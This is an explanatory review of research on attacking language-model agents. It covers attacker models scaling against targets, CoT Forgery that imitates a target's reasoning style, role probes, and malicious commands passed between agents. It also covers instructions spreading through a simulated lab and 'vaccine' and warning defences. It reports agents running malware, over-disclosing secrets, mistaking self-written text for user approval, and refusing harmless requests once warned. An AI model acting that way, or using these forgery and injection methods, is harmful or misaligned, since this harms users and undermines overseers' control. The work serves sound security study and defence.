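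Franco compared three models using two methods, a repeated search for a working prompt and a single persuasive rewording. The combined success rates were 5.76% for Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.19% for the newer Fable 5.1. Persuasive rewording succeeded 0.42% of the time on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1, which accounted for most of the difference between them. Franco used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1, which may have exaggerated the increase, but the result does not support the assumption that each release is safer than the last.

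### Do stronger models erode the safeguards of older ones?

Hagendorff and colleagues call their result evidence of "alignment regression". They mean that each generation of more capable models may weaken the safety of earlier ones, because people can use the new models' reasoning to attack the old. Their experiment compares four attacker models from about the same time, one of which mostly failed, so it does not test this claim directly.

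In a better test, Panfilov and colleagues ran more than 600 pairings of attackers and targets, and measured each model's general ability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. More capable models were better attackers and harder to jailbreak. The success of an attack depended on the gap in ability between the two models.

Their formula uses the logit of a proportion, logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which stretches out differences near 0 and 1. If *a* is the attacker's exam score and *t* the target's, the typical relationship is

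logit(success rate) = 1.73 × (logit(*a*) − logit(*t*)) − 0.79

A request counts as a success here if any of up to 25 attempts works. When attacker and target are equally capable, the predicted success rate is 31%. An attacker that scores 80% on the exam is predicted to succeed on 71% of requests against a target that scores 60%. If the two models swap roles, the prediction falls to 8%.

This supports part of the claim, since a model that stays in service unchanged becomes easier to jailbreak as better attackers appear. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, adds that an attacker can develop prompts on an advanced model and reuse them on a weaker one, where several methods succeeded more often. But Panfilov's results do not imply that models in general are becoming less safe, because the same increase in ability that improves attackers also makes newer targets more resistant.

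Capability is also only a rough guide to how well a model resists jailbreaks. Four early Llama models were much harder to jailbreak than their exam scores predicted, probably because of heavier safety training. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) reports no consistent link between a target's size and its resistance to attacks over several turns. In the same experiments, a target became substantially more resistant with extended reasoning turned on. Reasoning can therefore help the target as well as the attacker, although an attacker can try to forge the target's reasoning.

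The results from Feng and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the formula. Their 7-billion-parameter model is far less capable than GPT-6 Astra, yet after training it succeeded on 38% to 61% of requests. Panfilov and colleagues had warned that their formula might not hold for attackers with specialised training, because a general exam does not measure what that training adds. Older models are therefore at risk from small, specialised attackers as well as from each new generation of general-purpose models.

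Developers can use specialised attackers too. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacker model alongside a varied group of defenders. The attacker was rewarded for successful attacks, and the defenders were rewarded for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. The attacker found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6, which the company describes as its most resistant model yet. The work mainly concerned prompt injection, so it is only indirect evidence about persuasion. It does show that a stronger attacker can improve the next model's defences, but products that still use an older model don't benefit from that training.

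## Reasoning written by one model and mistaken by another for its own

The attacker models in the previous section had to persuade their targets to comply. Forged reasoning can make persuasion unnecessary, because a target that mistakes an attacker's text for its own earlier thinking may act as though it has already considered the request and decided to help.

Reasoning models are designed to build on their traces, because they would gain little from reaching conclusions if they re-examined every one. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, measured how much the trace determines whether a model refuses. They gave four open models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. Each model wrote five traces per request and five answers from each trace, and an automated judge scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). Fixing the trace substantially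 reduced the variation in scores for all four models. For gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, the average standard deviation within a trace was 0.003, so the score was almost certain once the model had finished reasoning. In a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00.

Those traces were under the correct role tags. An attacker can usually write only in a user message or on a web page, so forged reasoning works only if the target model accepts it under the wrong tag.

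### Forged reasoning in a chat and on a web page

Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that targets often mistake another model's reasoning for their own. Their paper, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describes an attack called CoT Forgery, after "chain of thought", another term for the reasoning trace. The attacker gives an auxiliary model a harmful request and samples of the target's reasoning. The auxiliary model writes text that resembles the target's trace and concludes that the target should comply. The attacker then sends the request and the forgery in one message. The method doesn't need access to the target's weights or more than one attempt.

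They tried this on 313 harmful requests and six OpenAI models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5. Without the forgery, the requests succeeded 0% to 4% of the time, and the models' official safety reports gave similar figures for standard jailbreaks. With the forgery, the average success rate was about 60%. The rate exceeded 80% for the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and ranged from 17% to 52% for the GPT-5 models. Repeated attempts inflated the 97% that Hagendorff and colleagues reported, but not these figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the forgeries and judged the responses, so any systematic mistakes in its judging would affect all six results.

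In a second test, Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise a web page. The agent could run commands and had a file of secrets in its workspace. The researchers prepared 100 Wikipedia pages in two versions, one with a hidden command to upload the secrets and one that also included forged reasoning in favour of the command. They counted any attempt to upload the file as a success, even if the upload failed. The command alone succeeded 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and 0% to 2% on the other models. Adding the forged reasoning raised the rate to 56% to 70% on every model. When the researchers replaced the judge with other models, the verdicts on all 200 samples stayed the same.

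The attack also worked on three models from Chinese developers: GLM-4.6 (92%), Kimi-K2-Instruct (84%) and MiniMax-M2 (74%). Attackers can exploit visible reasoning in other ways too. *AutoRAN* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes refining attacks with the reasoning that targets reveal as they refuse, and reports success rates approaching 100% against several commercial models.

### Style counts for more than argument

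To test whether the forgeries needed good arguments to work, Ye and colleagues had the auxiliary model give absurd reasons for complying, such as irrelevant details about the user. These forgeries succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. If the target had been weighing the arguments, it should have rejected far more of the absurd ones.

They then had the auxiliary model rewrite each forgery in ordinary language, with instructions to keep the content but remove the wording and syntax typical of the target's reasoning. Average success fell from 61% to 10%, and it fell sharply on every model. This comparison assumes that the rewriting left the argument intact, but small losses of meaning probably mattered little, given how well the absurd arguments worked.

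According to the web version of *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, OpenAI's reasoning models were easy to imitate because their style at the time was especially distinctive. The researchers developed the attack in late 2025 for an OpenAI contest to find flaws in its models, and they won.

### How a role probe works

These results suggest that a target identifies its own reasoning by its style. To look for this inside the model, Ye and colleagues built classifiers called role probes. Real conversations make poor training data for such a probe, because text with a user tag also tends to sound like a user, and the probe could learn either feature. They avoided the problem in four steps:

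1. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text, none of it from conversations.
2. They made five copies of each passage and gave each copy the tags of a different role: system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool.
3. They ran all the copies through the model and recorded its hidden state at each token, which is the list of numbers that represents the token partway through the network. They left out the tags themselves.
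4. They trained a linear classifier to predict the role from the hidden state.

The passages are identical across roles, so only the effect of the tags can help the classifier. For a token *t* with hidden state *h_t*, it gives each role *r* a probability

P(*r* | *h_t*) = exp(*w_r* · *h_t* + *b_r*) / Σ_*s* exp(*w_s* · *h_t* + *b_s*)

where training sets the weights *w* and the constants *b*, and the sum runs over all the roles. The probability for the reasoning role is the token's CoTness:

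CoTness(*t*) = P(CoT | *h_t*)

Userness, Toolness, Assistantness and Systemness are the same measure for the other four roles.

### Correct, missing and false tags

Ye and colleagues first applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening between a user and gpt-oss-20b. They kept the words the same and changed only the tags. The passages that the model had originally written as reasoning gave these averages:

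| Tags on the conversation | CoTness of the reasoning passages |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| Everything tagged as user text | 85% |

With correct tags, the user's words averaged 3% CoTness and the model's answers 5%, so the probe could distinguish the roles. It gave almost the same result when the tags were missing or false. When the tags were false, the reasoning passages had only 2% Userness despite being tagged as user text.

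The pattern held across 200 real conversations and four models. Users' messages wrapped in tool tags kept a Userness of 76% to 88%, and their Toolness never exceeded 20%. The models' own answers kept an Assistantness of 85% to 98%.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that boundaries between roles do not exist in the model's internal representations. On gpt-oss-20b, tool tags lowered the Userness of users' messages from 99.7% to 87.6%, so the tags had some effect. The probe also reads only one projection of the hidden state for each role. It shows that style and tags affect the same projection, and a footnote limits the claim to this overlap, but the model could still keep a separate record of the tags elsewhere. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) treated the work as confirmation that models cannot distinguish their own privileged text from a user's. Schneier on Security's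 *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026) drew the narrower conclusion that models learn to recognise a role's style as well as its tags, which fits the measurements better.

The position of text can also mislead a model. On gpt-oss-20b, Systemness depended mainly on how early the text appeared. Untagged text at the start of a sequence approached 100%, while a correctly tagged system prompt placed 100 tokens in averaged about 5%. This may help explain why models follow the later parts of long system prompts less reliably. In 160 cases where the system prompt and the user gave conflicting instructions, the ratio of Systemness to Userness was a better predictor than text length of which one the model would follow.

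### Measured confusion and attack success

In the chat attacks on gpt-oss-20b, the forgeries averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning. An imitation can exaggerate the features that the model associates with its own thinking. When the forgeries were rewritten in ordinary language, their average fell to 29%.

Ye and colleagues also changed one feature of the style at a time:

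| Change to the forgery | CoTness | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Pronouns | 75% | 58% |
| One typical two-word phrase | 65% | 42% |
| Five typical phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Sentence structure | 42% | 26% |
| All stylistic features | 20% | 10% |

The attack's success rate falls almost step by step as CoTness falls, and replacing a single phrase lowers the success rate by 19 percentage points. The order of the rates is more reliable than their exact values. The paper attributes these figures to gpt-oss-20b, but its main results put the attack's success rate on that model above 80%, and 61% is the average across all six models.

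When the researchers sorted 626 forgeries into groups by CoTness, attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest group and 90% in the highest. Much of this rise probably repeats the earlier result, because half of the forgeries were rewritten versions, which had both low CoTness and low success rates.

The agent test was more independent. Users have no uniform style to remove, so the researchers kept one upload command fixed and varied the text around it in 212 ways. Some versions stated in plain words who was speaking, some borrowed the formatting of other chat models, and some gave no clue. The researchers then measured the Userness of the command alone. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. Versions that claimed to come from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness.

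Perhaps those versions were just better attacks for some other reason. A regression that controlled for the claimed role still found a strong effect of Userness. For text that claimed to come from an assistant, the fitted relationship was

logit(success rate) = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness

which predicts a success rate of 10% when Userness is zero and 70% when it is 0.5. Minor differences in spacing and punctuation were enough to change Userness, and the chance of success changed with it.

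### Does role confusion cause the attacks to succeed?

These experiments measured how changes to the text affected both the probe and the model's behaviour. They show that style and claimed roles affect the attack's success, but not that the effect works through the model's internal representation of who is speaking, because the same cues could influence the probe and the behaviour separately. Kimi-K2-Instruct complicates the question further because it is not a reasoning model and has no reasoning trace of its own to confuse with a forgery, yet the attack succeeded on it 84% of the time.

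Evidence from newer models is mixed. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five internal signals on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B, using 2,000 prompt injections for each model and 1,000 harmless prompts. Each signal's AUROC is the probability that it ranks a random attack above a random harmless prompt, where 0.5 is chance. A role probe adapted to measure Systemness scored 0.822 on Qwen and 0.802 on Gemma for successful attacks, and 0.631 and 0.757 for failed ones. A measure of how far the model's attention had shifted from the user's task scored higher on successful attacks, at 0.949 and 0.887.

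This only weakly supports role confusion as the general mechanism. The injected text was in the user message, under a plain heading, so the test did not show whether style can override a tool tag. Of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, 234 also included wording that presented the injected instruction as authoritative, and that wording may itself have raised Systemness.

A direct test has to change the hidden state without changing the text. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) did this with small Qwen2.5 models in *Readable Before Actionable*. They defined role by what the user had authorised. In half of the prompts, the user asked the model to carry out a command, and in the other half, to summarise a note containing the same command. A classifier could distinguish the two cases from the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with an AUROC of about 0.92, even after the researchers reversed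 the link between role and quotation marks. These models therefore represent the difference between an instruction and quoted data when the surrounding request makes it clear.

Yu and colleagues then calculated a role direction *d*, the normalised difference between the average hidden states for instructions and for data. They took two prompts that called for different tools and copied only the part of the hidden state along *d* from one to the other:

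*h*′ = *h* + *d* (*d* · (*h*_donor − *h*))

In layers 18 to 22 of Qwen2.5-7B, copying the hidden state's component along *d* from one prompt to the other switched the model's choice of tool in 82% to 98% of cases. Copying everything except that component switched it in 4% to 7%. In layers 8 to 16, copying the component along *d* never switched the choice. The two prompts differed in the tool they required and not in who was speaking, so the direction evidently encodes more than the speaker's role. In a separate and more relevant experiment, reducing the component along *d* lowered attack success on Qwen2.5-7B from 46% to 26% and left accuracy on ordinary tasks unchanged. On the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

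Results differed between two larger models. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, shifted hidden states along the direction that separates user text from tool text. This changed how often attacks succeeded on gpt-oss-20b, but a shift of matched size had no effect on Qwen3-30B. Shifting Qwen3-30B's hidden states along a different direction, calculated by comparing injections the model followed with ones it resisted, did change its behaviour. Userness predicted attack success on gpt-oss-20b at all 12 layers examined, but did not predict it on Qwen3-30B. Russinovich concludes that the role signal is a "model-specific correlate" of obeying an injection.

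A Qwen3-30B model was also one of the four in the test with false tags, where users' messages kept 76% Userness inside tool tags. Style can therefore override tags in a model's internal representation without controlling whether the model obeys. The rises from 9% to 90% and from 2% to 70% both come from gpt-oss-20b, where shifting the role signal did affect attacks. The failure of that shift to affect attacks on Qwen3-30B is not conclusive, because the direction that best predicts a role may not be the one the network uses when it acts. Role confusion is a well-supported cause of successful attacks on gpt-oss-20b but only a plausible one on other models. The evidence that style affects success comes from the rewriting experiment, which doesn't depend on the probes and covered all six OpenAI models.

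### Newer models and distrust of their own reasoning

By June 2026, the leading closed models could mostly resist forged reasoning, according to the web version of *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They appear to do so by detecting that a passage does not match the style of their own reasoning. If so, they still identify who wrote a passage by its style, only more strictly, and a better imitation might succeed.

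Ye and colleagues argue that this defence makes a model's trace a less reliable explanation of what the model does. A model that checks reasoning-like text for signs of forgery has to check its genuine reasoning too, so it may not always act on the conclusions it has written down. That would make it harder to monitor a model by reading its trace. The argument is reasonable, but they did not measure the effect.

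Role confusion can also occur without an attacker. According to the same web version, Claude models sometimes write text that sounds like a user's command and later treat it as a real instruction. An agent that needs a person's approval before it acts could therefore write the approval itself and mistake it for the person's.

### Rewriting guidance in a neutral style

If style gives text authority, a system could have a model rewrite all guidance in plain language before passing it on. Ye and colleagues ran the rewriting experiment to explain the attack, not to test a defence, but the fall from 61% to 10% suggests that rewriting would stop most forged reasoning of this kind. It could also remove false claims about who is speaking, which the most user-like versions of the upload command relied on. Anthropic's advisor tool already takes a simpler precaution. Its server discards the advisor's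 reasoning and returns only the advice.

Rewriting would help less against instructions that were already plainly worded. If the hotel page in the Lisbon example gave a false address for bookings, a faithful rewriter would keep it because it looks like ordinary information. Russinovich studied attacks of this type, in which the agent takes a legitimate action but uses a detail that the attacker chose. Suppressing the internal signal for obeying injections cut the success of authoritative-sounding versions by 65% to 79%, but cut the success of a bare instruction by only 34%. In the successful attacks, the model typically copied the injected sentence into its own reasoning, within the correct tags, and then acted on it.

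On some models, a neutral style might even help the attacker. Russinovich varied how much authority an injection claimed. Success rose with the strength of the claim on gpt-oss-20b, but peaked below the strongest level on Gemma 4 31B and GLM-4.5-Air. On Gemma, an explicit claim to override earlier instructions stopped all 72 attacks that changed a detail. A blatant claim may help a model recognise an attack, and a rewriter that softened the claim would remove that clue.

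The rewriter must read the hostile text, so an injection could take control of it first. The experiment did not test this risk, because the auxiliary model was rewriting text that it had written itself and that was not aimed at it. The rewriter's style could also mislead the subagent. In the test with false tags, text the model had written still registered as its own words when placed inside tool tags. If the orchestrator, the rewriter and the subagent all run the same model, neutral guidance may sound to the subagent like something it wrote earlier. A rewriter from another developer might reduce this effect, but these experiments don't show by how much.

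Rewriting can also erase accurate clues to a statement's origin, as summaries do in *Compaction Laundering*. The software would need to record the source outside the text that the rewriter can change. Koyluoglu's form-filling advisor avoids most of these problems, but it can give only the advice that its developer anticipated.

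## Requests from a fellow agent that a model would refuse from a user

Forged reasoning works when a model mistakes another model's text for its own. A model may also comply with a request because it recognises that the request comes from another agent. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested this by trying to make 18 models run malicious software.

### One harmful action, three routes

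Each target model controlled an agent with access to a command line, and the researchers delivered the request in three ways. On the direct route, they sent it as a user's message. On the document route, an innocent user asked a question, and the agent looked up a document in which the attacker had hidden the request. The peer route also began with such a document, but the agent that read it had no command line, so it passed the request to a second agent that had command-line access.

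| Route | Models that ran the software | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 17 of 18 | 94.4% |
| Document | 15 of 18 | 83.3% |
| Peer | 18 of 18 | 100% |

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy, and they suggest that safety training mainly covers conversations with people. But only one model, Llama 4, refused the direct request and then complied when it came from a peer agent. Two others, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3, resisted the request when it came through a document but not when it came from a peer.

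The percentages also don't show the number of attempts. The researchers combined two persuasive messages with three versions of the command to make six prompts, and ran each prompt up to three times. That allows up to 18 runs per model on each route, or 324 for all the models together. A model counted as vulnerable if the software ran even once. A model that complied 5% of the time would have a 60% chance of counting as vulnerable after 18 independent runs.

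The paper's detailed results are more informative, because they give a verdict for every combination of model and prompt. These are the numbers of prompts that worked:

| Model | Direct | Document | Peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
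| The other 14 models | 74 of 84 | 61 of 84 | 70 of 84 |
| All 18 models | 80 of 108 | 63 of 108 | 88 of 108 |

Across all the models, requests from a peer agent worked for 81% of combinations, compared with 74% for requests from a user. The whole increase comes from the four models that best resisted users. For the other 14, requests from a peer worked slightly less often than requests from a user.

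### Trust in a peer or a plainer request

Lupinacci and colleagues kept the agents' internal structure the same on every route, and argue that only trust between agents can therefore explain the difference. However, the wording of the request also changed. On the direct and document routes, the target model read the command alongside a message pressing it to act at once. On the peer route, the first agent read that message and passed on only the command. The pressure may persuade some models, but it may also alert more careful ones, which would not get that warning on the peer route.

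The target's role also differed between the two routes. On the direct route it served a user. On the peer route its system prompt described it as an assistant that other agents invoke to complete specific operations, and it saw neither the user's question nor the document, so it had less evidence that the command was out of place.

A cleaner experiment would send the bare command from a user and the high-pressure version from an agent, with the same system prompt each time. The paper reports neither combination. The experiment shows that passing a command from one agent to another can get past a model's refusals, but it doesn't show that the model complied because the sender was an agent.

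A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that models don't trust their peers unconditionally. The researchers gave GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash only a tool for checking network connections, and attached the malicious command to the address the models were supposed to check. The attack worked on all three models by the direct and document routes. It failed on all three by the peer route because the second agent used the address and discarded the rest, whereas a model that obeyed its peers without question would have passed on the whole text. When the researchers substituted a tool with more powerful options, the peer route worked again on all three.

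The paper also offers the simpler explanation that models treat having a tool as permission to use it. That would explain why 17 models ran the software for a user. Five of them did so despite having identified a request as malicious.

All 18 models date from November 2024 to July 2025, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the three-route test on models from 2026. The closest evidence comes from He and colleagues, who compared a request in a file with the same request delegated to a subagent, but their comparison changed the context as well as the sender.

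### Labels, rank and strangers

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) separates the sender's label from the text more cleanly. Its researchers took questions that a model answered correctly on its own, then showed the model a wrong draft answer. They kept the draft the same and changed only the description of its source. These are the numbers of correct answers that became wrong on questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining several facts:

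| Source given for the draft | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No draft shown | 1 of 64 | 1 of 64 | 0 of 70 |
| A teammate | 17 of 64 | 10 of 64 | 3 of 70 |
| An unverified tool | 16 of 64 | 8 of 64 | 3 of 70 |
| None | 18 of 64 | 10 of 64 | 6 of 70 |
| A teammate, with a reminder to put the evidence first | 16 of 64 | 7 of 64 | 4 of 70 |

The draft misled the models about equally often under every label. Attributing it to a teammate gave it no extra influence, and attributing it to an unverified tool barely reduced its influence. The experiment tested factual mistakes, so labels might still affect how models respond to harmful requests differently. Mao and colleagues found that labels can also matter earlier, by affecting which subagents an orchestrator consults.

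The sender's rank may matter more than the fact that it is an agent. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) reports that agents complied with another agent's unsafe requests more often when the requester had higher status. Some of the requests were trivial, such as one for a dirty joke, so the result may not extend to serious harm. Rank could also explain the result for the peer route, where the second agent was a subordinate whose only job was to carry out what the first agent sent.

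Agents can also be too obliging towards people. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents did most of the tasks that people other than their owners requested, and one handed over records of 124 emails. They refused only tasks that looked overtly suspicious, such as transferring their configuration files. A bare command from another agent may likewise succeed if it doesn't look suspicious to the model.

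### When the prompt specifies how much to trust

None of these studies varied trust directly. Xu, Qi and colleagues tried to do so with pairs of agents in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). One agent, the custodian, held sensitive information, and the other, the seeker, needed help with a task. In one example, a project manager needs the total cost of a team's salaries, and the custodian has every employee's name, pay and address. The total is the minimum necessary information, and sharing anything more counts as over-disclosure.

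The researchers wrote 19 scenarios and set the custodian's trust in the seeker to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. They recorded 1,488 conversations, which they call interaction chains, and calculated the over-exposure rate (OER), the share of conversations in which the custodian disclosed too much. These are the rates for four models running in the same agent software:

| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
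|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

A second measure, authorization drift (AD), is the variance of the three rates:

AD = ⅓ Σ_τ (OER(τ) − mean OER)²

Here τ is the trust level. AD was lowest for GPT, at 0.024, and highest for Llama 3 8B, at 0.078. A low AD means that disclosure changes little with trust, but disclosure may still be common. In a second agent program, AutoGen, DeepSeek had an AD of 0.007 because it already disclosed too much in 38% of conversations at the lowest trust level. That is three times its rate in the first program, so the software around a model can matter as much as the trust setting.

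The table overstates the effect of trust alone. As the researchers define it, the trust setting also adjusts how strictly the custodian refuses and how much detail it adds, so raising trust directly loosens the safeguards, and the increase in disclosure is partly built into the design. The experiment shows that a developer who configures agents to cooperate freely should expect leaks, but it is much weaker evidence that models disclose more because they have come to trust another agent.

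In one scenario, a gold company's warehouse is on fire, and the manager cannot move the gold without help. Sharing the entry code with an employee may be the right decision, but the study's conservative measure apparently counts it as over-disclosure. The researchers also spread the 1,488 conversations across six pairings of model and software, 19 scenarios and three trust levels, so each combination has only about four conversations on average.

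Xu and colleagues describe a trade-off in which trust also makes the agents more successful at their tasks. But the success rates they quote for Llama 3 8B are the same three numbers as its over-exposure rates, so the benefits of trust in this experiment are unclear.

The average over-exposure rate was 41% when the seeker made an unexpected or urgent request, but 20% when someone openly impersonated another party. Like the evidence on wording, this smaller finding suggests that models are more likely to refuse a request that looks like an attack than one that looks like work.

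The researchers also tested two defences. The first split each secret among several custodians so that none could reveal all of it. At the highest trust level, this lowered over-exposure from 50% to 39% for DeepSeek and from 71% to 38% for Llama 3 8B. At the lowest level, it raised the rates to 21% and 15%. The custodians exchanged more messages, and the measure counted some of these as exposure. The second defence added a guardian agent that checked the custodian's answers before release. It lowered the rates at the highest trust level to 40% for DeepSeek and 36% for Llama 3 8B.

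### What developers' rules say about other agents

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives another agent a special right to request something harmful. The April version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) states that a model should obey users and developers except in categories that require refusal or extra caution. Running malicious software for an attacker should fall under that exception no matter who asks. The models that ran it at a peer's request therefore made a mistake about harm, whatever authority they assigned to the peer.

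Authority matters more for harmless requests. The Model Spec has no role for another agent, so a delegated task has a user's authority if it arrives as a user message and none if it arrives as a tool result. The first version of the Spec, as quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, already required models to treat instructions in tool outputs and quoted text as information.

Anthropic's constitution bases an agent's authority on its position, so an orchestrator has authority over its subagents but not the reverse. Claude should also treat instructions from an agent it is not working for as information rather than commands.

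The document route in the malicious software experiment is the clearest test of OpenAI's rule, because the agent got the hidden request through a search tool. OpenAI's four models ran the software in 14 of 24 combinations of model and prompt. The rule was already public when these models were in use, so writing it down was evidently not enough to make them follow it.

The results for requests from a peer agent are harder to compare with Anthropic's rules. The first agent delegated a task to the second, so under the constitution the second should treat the first much as it would an operator or a user. The two Claude models ran the software for 9 of 12 prompts when the request came through a peer, and for 3 of 12 when it came from a user. They seem to have given an agent more authority than a person, although the change in wording may explain the difference. Both models predate the constitution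 of January 2026, so these results do not show how well current Claude models follow it.

Even a model that followed the rules perfectly could have trouble with an innocent-looking request. A stranger's text gains authority when an agent allowed to delegate work passes it on, as in the Lisbon example. A similar gap in Google's ADK repository let a public agent trigger a privileged one.

### Instructions that spread through a laboratory

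In the experiments above, an instruction passed through at most two agents. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an instruction can keep passing from agent to agent. They simulated a chemistry laboratory staffed by seven agents, including a project manager, a literature specialist and a technician that operated a robot. The agents could message each other and run code.

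Each simulation began with an ordinary research task for the manager. After the agents had processed two messages, the researchers sent one of them an instruction to sabotage the laboratory. They chose the recipient at random but excluded the manager, who had authority over the others, and the technician, who would probably have obeyed without spreading the instruction. The sabotage usually succeeded only if one agent passed the instruction on and the technician acted on it. A simulation ended when the laboratory was sabotaged, the agents stopped sending messages, or they reached the message limit.

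The researchers ran each of 12 versions of the instruction three times, giving 36 simulations for every combination of model and defence. Across five OpenAI models from 2024 with no defence, the sabotage succeeded in 42 of 180 simulations, or 23%. GPT-4o mini accounted for 18 of the 42.

The agents rewrote the instruction for each recipient, often as an urgent task or a warning, and rarely copied it word for word. The number of different malicious messages therefore grew well beyond the original 12, and a filter that searched only for the attacker's text would have missed many of them. Because of the rewriting, later agents also received the instruction in a fellow agent's ordinary style.

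The attacker didn't need access to the channels between agents, because the first agent sent the later messages itself once it had accepted the instruction. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) identifies the same pattern in three other studies and concludes that authenticating messages is not enough on its own. A signed message shows which agent sent it, but not whether an attacker influenced that agent. Paul and Nandy judged cascading attacks to have the greatest impact per success, because one compromised agent can affect the whole system, so even a modest success rate can matter.

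### Warnings and false memories

Peigné and colleagues tried four defences, applying each to all seven agents. Two were general warnings in the system prompt. The passive warning told agents to look out for jailbreaks and refuse them, and the active one also told them to alert the other agents.

The other two defences were "vaccines". A vaccine is a false memory, placed at the start of an agent's history, of receiving a malicious instruction and handling it safely. In the passive vaccine the agent refuses the instruction, and in the active vaccine it also warns the other agents. The remembered incident was unrelated to the sabotage under test. In one version, it was an order to ship the laboratory's microscopes to an outside address.

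A vaccine is a false history that works for the same reason as forged reasoning: the agent accepts text it never wrote as part of its own past. It gives the agent an example to follow instead of only a general rule, as a warning would. In one simulation with active vaccines, the first agent still accepted the malicious instruction, but its messages made the other agents suspicious, and they contacted one another and contained the attack.

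To measure the cost, the researchers ran a second experiment. They took 30 agents partway through ordinary work, added each defence in turn, and sent them six odd but harmless requests. An agent that refused such a request was being less cooperative without preventing any harm. The table gives the results for all five models together:

| Defence | Simulations with sabotage | Harmless requests accepted |
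|---|---|---|
| None | 42 of 180 | 87.1% |
| Passive warning | 23 of 180 | 52.3% |
| Active warning | 22 of 180 | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 30 of 180 | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 18 of 180 | 87.6% |

The warnings roughly halved the sabotage but also made the agents refuse many more legitimate requests. Active vaccines prevented slightly more sabotage than the warnings, but the difference is only four or five simulations and could be chance. The two differed much more in their effect on cooperation, which active vaccines did not measurably reduce.

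The averages combine very different results from different models. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, both warnings prevented all sabotage, but acceptance of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 26.1% with the passive warning and to 16.7% with the active one. The passive vaccine also prevented all sabotage and left acceptance at 91.7%. On GPT-4o mini, the same vaccine had no effect, and sabotage still succeeded in half of the simulations. Warnings made GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe, raising the number of successful attacks from 5 of 36 to 10 with the passive version and 12 with the active one. A developer would have to test a defence on the model that will use it.

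These results don't establish that vaccines have no downsides. The second experiment measured whether an agent would follow one strange request, not whether the team finished its research. Agents are also vulnerable partly because they are willing to follow strange requests, so some of the refusals caused by the warnings may have been sensible caution. The researchers used fairly simple attacks, none designed to overcome a vaccine. A newer model that can detect text it did not write might also disregard a false memory.

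Robinson and colleagues found a similar drawback to warnings. When they warned executors that advice might be manipulative, the executors lost most of the benefit of good advice. Both experiments used a general warning that did not help the model decide which messages to distrust.

*Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) examines that decision in six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models played a team game that penalized them for verifying a teammate's work, and the researchers measured trust by how often a model verified it anyway. One teammate was scripted to be reliable in some tests and unreliable in others. The agent that formed trust fastest and committed to its decisions won every scenario involving adversity. The agent that never formed trust lost all of them, and 99% of its deaths came from a penalty for indecision, not from misplaced trust.

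The game concerned unreliable teammates, so it does not show that early trust is safe when an attacker may control one of them. An agent could have a perfect record until it reads a document that hijacks it. The models also differed in which teammates they checked after something went wrong. GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro mostly checked the teammate responsible, while Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet checked the whole team again, including teammates that had never made a mistake. Checking only the culprit saves effort when one agent is faulty, but it could miss an instruction that the culprit has already passed on.

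## A public agent that could trigger a privileged one in Google's ADK repository

In the experiments on trust between agents, a model decided whether to act on another agent's request, but in the code repository of Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) for Python, ordinary software decided by checking which account had posted a comment. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), published by the company Pillar Security on August 3, explained how a stranger could pass this check by getting a public agent to write the comment. Developers use ADK to build their own agents, and it has been downloaded more than 90 million times, according to dev.ua's *Google tools detect first-ever attack by one AI agent on another*, so malicious code in it could reach many other products.

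### Two agents with different authority

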